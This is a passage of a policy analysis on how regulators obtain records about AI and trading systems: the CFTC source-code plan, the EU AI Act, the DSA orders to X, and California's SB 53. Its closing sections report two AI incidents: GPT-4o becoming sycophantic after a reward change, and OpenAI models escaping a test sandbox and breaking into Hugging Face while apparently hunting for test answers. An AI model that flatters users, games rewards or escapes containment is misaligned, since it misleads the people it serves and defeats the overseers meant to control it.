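The risk depends heavily on how much code an agency holds and for how long. Suppose an agency has a 1 per cent chance each year of a breach that exposes everything it holds. If it stored the code of 120 firms for five years, the chance of a breach would be about 4.9 per cent, and the expected number of firms exposed would be about six. If it held one firm's code for a month, the expected number would be less than 0.001. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the comparison shows why the 2016 version was much safer than the central store of code that many commenters thought the CFTC wanted.

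Giancarlo suggested that officials read code only at the firm or on computers without an internet connection, and return it afterwards. In its 2016 document, the CFTC listed inspection at the firm and offline computers as steps that staff "could" specify, but did not put them in the rule. Since the agency was apparently willing to take these precautions, it had little to lose by making them binding.

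### The precedent for other industries

Giancarlo also predicted that other agencies would copy the rule. He wrote that the Department of Transportation might demand Tesla's "driverless steering source code", and that foreign governments, including China's, would demand source code from American companies. In 2015 he had said he knew of no other industry in which the federal government had such easy access to a firm's intellectual property.

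The part of this argument about the United States is weak, because the FDA and NHTSA already had strong powers to obtain companies' design records. NHTSA's later demands to Tesla did not rely on the CFTC's plan.

The worry about foreign governments was more realistic, and American negotiators have tried to address it by treaty. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement took effect on July 1, 2020, six days after the CFTC voted to withdraw its plan. Under article 19.16, a member country may not demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person from another member country. The ban in an earlier Pacific trade agreement, which the United States left before it took effect, covers only mass-market software and does not mention algorithms.

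The North American ban makes an exception that lets a regulatory body or a court require a company to preserve code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The CFTC's special call would probably have qualified, but a rule requiring every foreign developer to file its code before selling a driverless car probably would not, because the filing would be a condition of sale rather than part of a specific investigation.

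The clause affects the offices in this field unevenly:

- It does not restrict what US authorities can demand from US companies such as Tesla and Waymo, because it protects only owners from another member country.
- A vehicle regulator can use the exception. A fire department is not obviously a "regulatory body", and neither is an accident investigator that cannot make rules.
- A reward function written in code might count as an algorithm, which the agreement defines as a sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. A description of the reward in words, or a change log, is much less likely to fall under the ban.

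The three governments' first joint review of the agreement was due on July 1, 2026. If all three confirm that they want to continue, the agreement runs for another 16 years from that confirmation. If not, they must review it every year, and it expires in 2036 unless they extend it before then. A member can also leave on six months' notice. It is unclear whether the 2026 review has changed the source-code clause, but extending the agreement would not by itself alter the wording.

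American support for such clauses has varied. In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting a similar ban in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The text negotiators published in 2024 contains no such ban. The EU has agreed to similar bans in some of its trade deals, although its AI Act gives authorities access to source code in some cases.

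### When using a secret becomes taking property

At the CFTC's 2016 meeting, Giancarlo compared the special call to an unconstitutional taking of property without due process, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal for Proposed Regulation AT*. His comparison combines two separate limits on the government, one on taking property and one requiring due process.

The first is the Fifth Amendment's rule that the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court applied it to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the EPA test data to register its pesticides. The EPA could use such data to assess competitors' products and publish some of it. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it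 submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | It did not promise secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | The EPA would protect data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke that promise and reduced the data's value |
| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could use the data for other applicants and publish health and safety results | No |

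The outcomes in the last two rows differ because of prior notice. A company that knew the terms and still applied for registration had accepted them in exchange for the right to sell its product. Even where there was a taking, the Court did not stop the EPA from using the data, and Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation.

The CFTC's plan would have been closest to the middle row, because federal law bars the agency from publishing trade secrets and the 2016 version of the plan repeated that ban. If the CFTC had published a firm's code anyway, the firm would have had a good claim for compensation. Its claim would have been much weaker if officials had only read the code and kept it secret, since the code would have lost none of its value to the firm.

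An authority that oversees RL systems should settle the terms of sharing before it collects anything. A law could tell developers that the regulator will pass the hard limits and known failure conditions to fire departments. If the regulator promised complete secrecy and changed its policy after a fatal crash, it might have to pay developers for using files they had submitted under that promise. Whether it must pay is a constitutional question, separate from Exemption 4, which decides whether a federal agency may refuse a request from the public.

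Notice may not be enough where a company gets no special benefit in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a government benefit like a pesticide registration. A firm that trades its own money could argue that it is more like a raisin grower. A permit to run driverless taxis looks more like the pesticide registration, so a permit office probably has a stronger legal position than the CFTC had.

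The other limit is on searches. Also in 2015, in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the Court held that the city could not punish hotel owners for refusing to show police their guest registers unless the owners could first take their objections to a neutral decision-maker. A subpoena gives a firm that chance, because the CFTC must go to court to enforce it. The special call had no such step, and a vote of the commissioners is hardly a neutral review of the Commission's own request.

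Courts apply the rule for hotels less strictly to a few closely regulated industries, so the special call might have survived a legal challenge. The CFTC could have removed most of the doubt by letting a firm take its objections to a judge before it had to comply.

### Whether a reward function and change log would have been enough

For an RL trading system, the reward might be

r = p − λq² − cm

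where p is profit over a short period, q is the number of contracts the system is holding, m is the number of messages it sends to the exchange, and λ and c are weights that the designers choose. The formula is invented. A firm would lose little if it leaked, because almost every trading firm wants profit with limited risk. The valuable secrets are the data the system observes and the trained network that turns those data into orders.

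The weights would still interest an official, because if c is zero, the system would learn to limit its messages only if they reduce its profit. In September and October 2019, the volume of data from trading in one interest-rate future reportedly rose tenfold. Behnam cited this as an example of the disruptions that continued while the CFTC did nothing. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. No public account attributes the surge to RL, but such a penalty reduces p, so an RL system trained with the penalty included would learn to send fewer messages. The exchange could achieve this without seeing anyone's reward function, which is a point in favour of the CFTC's risk principles.

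A reward function would be much less useful for detecting manipulation. A system that trades honestly and one that has learned to place decoy orders could have the same reward function, since both are meant to make a profit. With an RL system, there may be no instruction to a programmer like the one in the Coscia case, so officials would have to check the activity logs to see what the system did. Participants in the CFTC's round table made a similar point about ordinary programs. They warned that code alone would not explain a strange trade, but said logs could show whether market data, a changed setting or part of the code had triggered it.

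Full source code might not explain an RL system's behaviour either. The code that runs a neural network can be short and fairly standard, while the system's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a program. An official would learn more by having the firm run the trained system on recorded market data, much as a driving system can be run in a simulator.

Design records would also have eased a problem with suppliers. Many firms trade with rented software, and the suppliers told the CFTC that they did not show customers their code. The 2016 version of the plan still made the trading firm responsible for giving the code to regulators. One supplier, Trading Technologies, argued that the CFTC could understand how its technology worked without seeing the code. A city that rents an RL controller for its traffic lights could face the same problem, and its supplier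 would probably be more willing to provide a description of the reward and a list of changes than its code.

A reward function, a change log and activity logs would therefore have met most of the CFTC's need with much less exposure, provided that officials could still subpoena the code in the remaining cases. The 2015 proposal already covered much of this by requiring firms to document each program's strategy and design and to record the purpose of every material change. In 2016 the CFTC wrote a section on source code that omitted both requirements and kept the demand for the code itself, which the firms objected to most.

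## European Union law on high-risk AI, general-purpose models and recommender systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk AI to explain the design in writing, the kind of description that the CFTC dropped. Officials can ask for source code only if that explanation and their own tests are not enough to determine whether the system complies with the Act.

That explanation would be closer to a Reward Report than most of what the authorities in the earlier cases could require. But as of December 2026, no developer of a high-risk system has to write one, because the EU postponed the duty in July. The duty also excludes driverless cars and most systems that rank what people see. The EU has a separate law for ranking systems, the Digital Services Act, which the European Commission has already used to demand internal documents from the social network X.

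### What the technical file contains

Under the Act, high-risk AI is AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or AI for listed uses, such as policing and road traffic. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must write a technical file and keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which include "what the system is designed to optimise for" and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made".

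The annex covers at least part of each of the seven sorts of record that an RL project produces.

| Record | What Annex IV requires | What a provider might still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The aim of the optimisation and "the relevance of the different parameters" | The formula, its weights and earlier versions |
| Simulator assumptions | The assumptions behind key design choices | How the simulator differs from the street |
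| Hard limits on actions | Measures for human oversight and risk management | How often the limits override the learned policy |
| Training data | Origin, scope, selection and main characteristics | Experience that the system generated for itself in a simulator |
| Test results | Metrics, test logs, and reports that someone has dated and signed | Informal trials that nobody logged |
| Rejected alternatives | Trade-offs made in order to meet the Act's requirements | Designs rejected for other reasons, such as cost |
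| Change log | "Relevant changes" over the system's life, and changes planned in advance | Changes that the provider considers irrelevant |

The annex does not mention the planning horizon, the discount rate or the time limit of a simulated trip. Yet in one of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined, a longer time limit doubled the crash rate that was acceptable under the reward function. A careful provider would list such settings among its key design choices, but omitting them would not obviously break the rule.

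A supplier could describe the reward function in terms that tell the reader very little. If the supplier of a traffic-light controller wrote that its system optimises "traffic flow", a reader would not learn that the reward function ignores pedestrians. "Total vehicle delay" would be a better description, and the formula would be better still. An official could reasonably object to the vague answer, because the Act requires the technical documentation to give authorities the necessary information "in a clear and comprehensive form".

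The phrase about parameters is also ambiguous. In an RL system, the parameters could be the weights in the reward, the variables the system observes, or the millions of learned numbers in its network, so a provider could choose the interpretation that reveals the least.

Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. Since July, firms with up to about 750 employees have also had this option, and many suppliers of traffic software are probably smaller than that. If the form has no field for the aim of the optimisation, their files may not state it.

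#### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot that advises the public, can perform many different tasks. Its developer must write a similar file, which again covers the rationale for key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for" (Better Regulation, *Annex XI*, 2024). Developers must include the listed information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (Future of Life Institute, *Annex XI*).

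Developers train many chatbots with RL, often using rewards from a second neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. A developer could truthfully write that its model optimises for human preference, but an emergency-management office would learn very little from that about what the chatbot will advise during a wildfire. The office would learn more from the instructions given to the people who compared the answers, especially any rule on when to send a user to the emergency services. Annex XI does not mention those instructions, but an official could argue that they are part of the training method, which the developer must describe.

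### Traffic lights, ambulances and driverless cars

European Union law lists AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic management as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amending law known as the digital omnibus, made it less certain that an RL controller for traffic lights would qualify, because it excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of purposes such as "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency", unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

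The supplier of a controller like the one Kwesiga and colleagues trained could argue that it only reduces delay, and that it cannot cause a collision because fixed rules block conflicting green lights. An official could reply that holding an ambulance at a red light for five minutes endangers the patient. The official's reply seems stronger, but the supplier decides first whether to write a file.

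Software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches police, fire crews and ambulances is also on the list. Here the emergency service is the customer, so the provider must give it instructions that describe known circumstances in which the system could endanger people. A dispatch centre will therefore receive some safety information without having to request it, but not the technical file.

The Act leaves cars, aircraft and several other products to their own approval laws, and only a few of its articles apply to them. A carmaker therefore does not have to write an Annex IV file, and the type-approval rules for driverless vehicles do not mention a training objective.

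This could change, because since July 27, 2026, the Commission has had to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including the technical file, into account when it writes new technical rules for these products. The European Union expects the sector laws to incorporate matching requirements "in due course" but sets no deadline. For industrial machinery, which it brought under the same arrangement in July, the Commission must write the matching requirements into machinery law, and they must apply by August 2, 2028.

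Member states may let companies test driverless cars on real roads to see whether the cars meet the Act's requirements. The company must first agree a test plan with an authority. Before agreeing to the plan, the authority could ask for a statement of what the car optimises for.

Medical devices remain fully under the Act for now, so a maker of RL software that recommends drug doses would need an Annex IV file as well as medical approval. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements it will relax because device law already gives equal protection.

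The amended Act comes closest to naming RL in a list of codes for the private bodies that certify high-risk AI. One code covers "AI systems that learn from their environment". Each body must state which codes it can handle, so a maker of RL-based devices may be able to find one that claims the right expertise. Suppliers of traffic controllers will not need a certification body, because the Act lets them assess their own systems.

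### What applies in December 2026

The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk AI because technical standards were late and many member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Duty or power | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| File for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| File for general-purpose models released before then | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
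| Commission's power to demand and evaluate such models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| File for listed uses, such as road traffic | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |
| File for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2027 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | Unchanged |

National authorities have had the power to read technical files since August 2026, but providers don't have to write them until December 2027. The AI Act's bans on certain practices already apply. The newest, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026.

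Systems that reach the market before the start date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, and the supplier may keep selling the same model after that date. A company that sold its first traffic controller in November 2027 could therefore go on selling that model without a file. Controllers meant for cities would still have to comply by August 2030, but one made for a private motorway operator might never have to.

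It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change of design. A controller retrained on a new town's traffic keeps the same reward, limits and code but may behave quite differently. If retraining does not count, the exemption could last as long as the supplier leaves the written design unchanged.

### National authorities and rights bodies

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. Under Article 74, a provider must give them full access to the technical file and the training and testing data, as far as their work requires it. The authorities have to request the file, because for most listed uses the provider does not send it to anyone unless asked.

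Source code is harder to get because the article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets two conditions. The authority must need the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and tests and checks based on the provider's own data and documents must have been "exhausted or proved insufficient". The trading firms that fought the CFTC's 2015 proposal would have found this rule much easier to accept.

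The conditions could make it harder for authorities to obtain an RL system's reward function, which is often a few lines of code. A provider could claim that the function is source code and that officials must try everything else first. The better answer is that the aim of the optimisation belongs in the technical file, however the provider stores it. An authority would be wise to ask for a written formula with its weights and avoid the word "code".

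Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have a separate right to documents under Article 77. The European Union changed the procedure in July, and these bodies now request the documents they need from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider if necessary. The documents must be in accessible language and a machine-readable format. If they do not show whether someone has broken the law, the body can ask for a test of the system.

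Going through another authority may be slower, but that authority may know better which records to request. An equality body that suspected that a traffic-control system made people in poorer districts wait longer could use this route to find out how the system's reward weighs side streets. A fire department could not use it, because it does not supervise or enforce fundamental rights. These articles also don't give accident investigators any access of their own.

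### The Commission's access to general-purpose models

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Developers give it their technical files on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* shows that the Commission may also demand any additional information it needs to assess compliance, so it can ask for more if a developer says too little about what a model optimises for. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request, which could help it avoid a vague first letter like the one NHTSA sent Tesla.

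If documents are not enough, the Office can test the model itself. It may also do so to investigate risks on a European scale, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* sets out. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, 2026, describes what the developer may have to open:

- the model through an ordinary programming interface, or through the company's internal systems
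- the source code and the model's weights, meaning the learned numbers in its network
- the computers that run the model
- the state of the model during a conversation, which officials may inspect and alter

The access may extend to anything the company's own employees can access. The list does not include the reward or the training environments, so the Office would probably have to request those as documents under Article 91.

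The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the Commission's test questions could train its next version on them, perhaps without meaning to cheat, and the next evaluation would then overstate the model's performance. Volkswagen's software also produced misleading test results, by reducing emissions when it recognised a laboratory test.

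The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must first consider any contracts an expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object that the expert is not independent. This may rule out many candidates, since people who understand how the largest models are trained have often worked for the companies that train them.

Since July, the Office has also been the only authority that enforces the Act against AI systems built into very large online platforms, and against most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. For these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order companies to keep documents. A company that ignores a binding information request risks a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual sales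 of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day, far more than NHTSA's daily fine for a violation.

If a high-risk system contains another provider's general-purpose model and a national authority cannot get information about that model, the authority can ask the AI Office for it. The Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant, according to the text published by Mishcon de Reya.

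### Police and migration files

When a police force, immigration office or asylum authority is itself the provider of a high-risk AI system for biometrics, law enforcement or migration, the technical file stays on its premises. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, the supervising authority, usually the data protection authority, must be able to see the file immediately on request or obtain a copy. Only staff with the right security clearance may read the file or the copy.

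This is on-site inspection with the important improvement that the supervisor can ask for a copy of the file at the first visit. It would be wise to take a copy each time, because the police force wrote the file and is the only other body that keeps it.

The rule does not apply when the police buy a system from a company, because the company is then the provider and keeps the file at its own offices. If a market surveillance authority shares information about such a system with another authority in confidence, and disclosure would endanger public or national security, the recipient must consult the police and the authority that shared the information before disclosing it. The exchange must not include "sensitive operational data" about police work.

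### Does Article 78 protect secrets too strongly?

The rest of Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, request only "strictly necessary" data, guard it against hackers, and delete it once they no longer need it. Recital 167 gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

The duty to delete could harm oversight of a system that keeps changing. An official who deletes a reward function after closing a case cannot compare it with the next version. An authority could reasonably argue that it still needs the old version for as long as the system is in use.

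Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* argues that Article 78 of the AI Act favours secrecy. It says that the Act does not define "strictly necessary", that a company can assert a trade secret with little evidence, and that officials may have to litigate before they can read anything because the Act has no procedure for settling the dispute. This is partly overstated, since Article 78 covers how officials treat information they have already obtained and does not let a provider refuse a valid request under Article 74. Gauci also quotes the article as stating that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement". The enacted text does not contain those words, but it lists the Act's "effective implementation" among the interests that officials must protect, which gives them a similar argument.

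The complaint about procedure is more convincing, because a provider can contest a request it thinks goes beyond what is strictly necessary, and the Act sets no deadline for resolving the dispute. Nobody will know how serious the problem is until authorities start requesting files on high-risk systems.

Söderlund's *High-risk AI transparency* is more favourable, arguing that the Act in effect creates "qualified transparency", under which vetted overseers can read what the public cannot, although several challenges remain. Gauci objects that the Act fails to distinguish disclosure to regulators from disclosure to the public. That objection is hard to accept, at least for general-purpose models. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes three separate channels for these models: a technical file for the authorities, information for companies that build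 on the model, and a public summary of the training content.

They want the company to justify each claim of secrecy, and an authority to decide the claim and record its reasons so that a court can review them. They rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check, and the firm that calculated the score would not explain it. The Court held that the firm could not decide the secrecy question itself and had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body would then weigh the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

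The ruling concerns a person's right to know how their own data is used, so an authority cannot rely on it directly to obtain a traffic controller's reward function. It still helps regulators, because the Court treated the secret as safe to disclose to a public authority.

Spina Alì and Yu (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, thought that the first draft of the Act unreasonably favoured secrecy. They proposed letting the public request access, as in medicines regulation, with the public's interest in safety weighed against the company's secrets. This would help a researcher or journalist more than a market surveillance authority, which can already demand the file.

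#### What qualified overseers would need

Gauci proposes secure rooms, funded by an industry levy, where experts can examine an algorithm, and panels of specialists to advise authorities that have none of their own. A company would have 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy. If it failed, the authority would automatically be allowed to read the material in a secure setting.

The Commission already has a similar power over providers of general-purpose models. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, it can set a deadline for a company to justify each confidentiality claim, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe every deletion. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under such a rule, Tesla would have risked losing confidential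 treatment by giving only its one-sentence public answer about the Cybercab.

The same regulation limits who can read other companies' secrets in the case file. A developer facing a fine may have outside lawyers and technical experts read them. It must name these people in advance, and they may not show its employees what they read. An outside expert who goes to work for the developer or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation must report it to the Commission.

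High-risk systems have no comparable procedure. The authorities may also lack staff who can tell whether a reward is badly weighted, since delays in setting up these authorities were one of the EU's reasons for postponing the rules. Without such staff, a secure room for reading the records would be of little use.

Emergency services do not qualify to read the confidential files, but Article 78 does not limit the right of the authorities that do to spread warnings. An authority that learned from a confidential file that a controller fails to recognise ambulances could warn every fire department in the country, as long as it left out how the controller works. The EU and its member states may also share confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement that protects it.

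### The demand for X's recommender documents

Most recommender systems are not high-risk under the AI Act, so their developers do not have to write the technical documentation described in Annex IV. The Digital Services Act applies to them whatever their risk class. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce their recommenders' contribution to risks such as harm to public health and public security. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit. If the Commission asks, they must explain how their recommenders work and how they designed and tested them.

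On January 17, 2025, the Commission used its powers on X, which it had been investigating since December 2023. It took three steps:

- X had to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it by February 15.
- X had to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of 2025.
- X had to give officials access to some of its commercial interfaces, so that they could study moderation and the spread of popular accounts for themselves.

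The retention order is worth copying. NHTSA had asked Tesla to describe planned changes, whereas the Commission required X to preserve the record of each change as it happened, so that officials could request it later. Under such an order, a company discloses no secrets because it keeps the documents, and it can no longer use routine deletion as an excuse for missing versions. However, the order does not require engineers to write anything down.

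#### What came of it

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X. It fined X for a misleading blue tick for paying users, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted public data, none of which concerned the recommender system.

The Commission kept that part of the case open. In January 2026 it extended the retention order to the end of the year and made X keep documents about Grok, the chatbot built into the platform. Later that month it widened the investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok. It is unclear whether the Commission has since reached a decision on the recommender. It does not appear to have published X's documents or any findings about them, so outsiders cannot tell how much officials learned from them.

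X has been less cooperative with prosecutors in Paris, who were conducting a criminal investigation. In July 2025 it announced that it had refused to give them its recommendation algorithm, partly because it considered the two experts who would examine the material hostile to the company. A rule like the one for general-purpose models would have dealt with that objection, because it lets a company challenge an expert's independence without withholding the records.

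The AI Office now enforces the AI Act against AI built into platforms such as X, while another part of the European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act. Either may use information obtained by the other in its own case "only provided the undertaking agrees". If an AI Office inspector found a document showing a dangerous change to a recommender, officials enforcing the Digital Services Act could not use it in their case without the company's consent unless they demanded it again under that Act.

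Emergency-management offices cannot demand recommender documents under either law. However, the Digital Services Act provides for voluntary crisis protocols, in which platforms agree to display official information prominently during an emergency. Such an agreement would be more useful to an office worried about its flood warnings than a copy of the ranking formula. Researchers have a stronger right, because a national regulator can approve them to study a very large platform's internal data, although the platform may ask for changes to the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets. A university could therefore investigate how warnings spread and share its findings with the office.

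#### Reinforcement learning at X

The code that the platform published in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, does not show RL in the ranking of its main feed. A neural network predicted the chance of each possible reaction to a post, and the software combined the predictions as

score = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of reaction i and wᵢ is a weight that the company had chosen. Like MovieLens, this looks only one step ahead. But the weights state what the system pursues much as a reward function would. In April 2023 a like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, while a report for abuse counted −369.

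In 2023, an emergency planner could have used the published weights to compare the scores of two posts. Suppose, with hypothetical percentages, that a flood warning would get likes from 20 per cent of readers, reposts from 2 per cent and no replies. It would score 0.12. A false rumour about the flood that would get likes from 5 per cent and replies from 5 per cent would score 0.70, nearly six times as much, before any other adjustment.

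In January 2026 X published the code of its new system, which uses a network adapted from an early version of Grok. The system still adds up weighted predictions, but X left out the values of the weights, so the planner could no longer repeat the calculation. Chatbots such as Grok are trained with RL, but the ranking network may not have been, since it uses Grok's structure for a different task.

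In 2022, Twitter researchers described a trial that used RL to decide whether to send people push notifications, taking into account effects over several days. They aimed to send fewer notifications without reducing activity on the platform. X has not said publicly whether it still uses this method. If it does, records of the objective and planning horizon could well be among the documents that the Commission ordered X to keep.

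## US state laws that send AI developers' safety reports to public offices

Companies train most chatbots partly with reinforcement learning, so a change to the reward can, within a day or two, alter the advice that millions of people receive. In the European Union, the developer of such a model must keep a file on what the model optimises for, and officials can ask to see it. US federal law imposes no such duty. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish or report safety information, and in California the reports go to the state's emergency-management office. But California's law, the model for the other two, does not require developers to report a reward function or a change to one.

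### A new reward signal in April 2025

The best-documented change of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such a model. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of data and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then applies RL, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Companies train agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in much the same way, but the reward usually depends more on whether the agent completed the task.

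On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a model update with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people. It was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which OpenAI acknowledged could be a risk to mental health. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

OpenAI thinks that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simplified reward shows how that can happen:

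r = (1 − w)a + wu

Suppose an answer's total score gives weight w to user ratings and 1 − w to the main signal. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer leads by 0.2 − 0.6w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third. When w is a quarter, the candid answer leads by 0.05, but a second change that favoured flattery by 0.06 would reverse the order.

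These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes a similar combination. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. To understand the update, an official would therefore need the old and new weights and a list of everything else that changed at the same time.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because thumbs-up ratings are among the measures OpenAI uses in such trials, and it had just trained the model to earn them. OpenAI released the model and later called that decision "the wrong call".

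### What OpenAI disclosed

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. On April 29 it published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI first described the new reward signal on May 2, eight days after the release began. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and that it had said too little in its release notes.

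OpenAI posted both accounts on its website, and neither mentions a report to a public office. They also leave out the weights, the testers' comments and the results of the trial. Still, the second post is close to an entry in a Reward Report's change log, although OpenAI wrote it after the harm. It is much more informative than Tesla's one-sentence public answer about the Cybercab, and OpenAI does not seem to have lost any valuable secret by publishing it.

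### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Reinforcement learning appears in SB 53 only in a provision that counts the computing a developer uses for it towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

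| Record | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | The public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | The public | By the time of release |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Report of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency | 24 hours after discovery |
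| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

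California requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage such risks, as the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee points out, and the state does not set the standards. However, the Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to follow the framework it has published. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which lawmakers reduced from $10 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. NHTSA can fine a carmaker far more for a related series of violations.

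Publication lets outsiders check a company's conduct. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

#### Redacted and confidential records

A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

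The Act does not give the Office of Emergency Services a right to read that full text. The Attorney General would presumably have to obtain it through an investigation or lawsuit, so the five-year rule is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. The rule also preserves only what the company wrote, so if a framework never mentioned the reward, the full text won't either.

The incident reports and the summaries of internal use are exempt from California's public-records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, but lawmakers replaced that requirement with confidential summaries. Only office staff with a specific need may read anything about internal use.

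The office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Cities and counties are not on the list. A fire chief would be most likely to hear of an incident under the 24-hour rule, and then only if the developer decided that the fire department was the appropriate authority. A city cannot pass its own law requiring developers to send it these reports, because SB 53 overrides local rules on how these developers manage catastrophic risk.

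### What the emergency office has received

Developers and members of the public file reports through a secure portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had arrived. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, did not give a number. He said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on recent incidents, and that OpenAI's had not met the reporting threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

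In that incident, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, and the models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, behavior that resembles reward hacking. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, told Mission Local that RL was "the exact issue" behind the incident. He may be right, but OpenAI was testing the models rather than training them at the time, and it is unclear from its public account how much their earlier training contributed.

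KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the escape. The incident did not kill or injure anyone or cause a catastrophe, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

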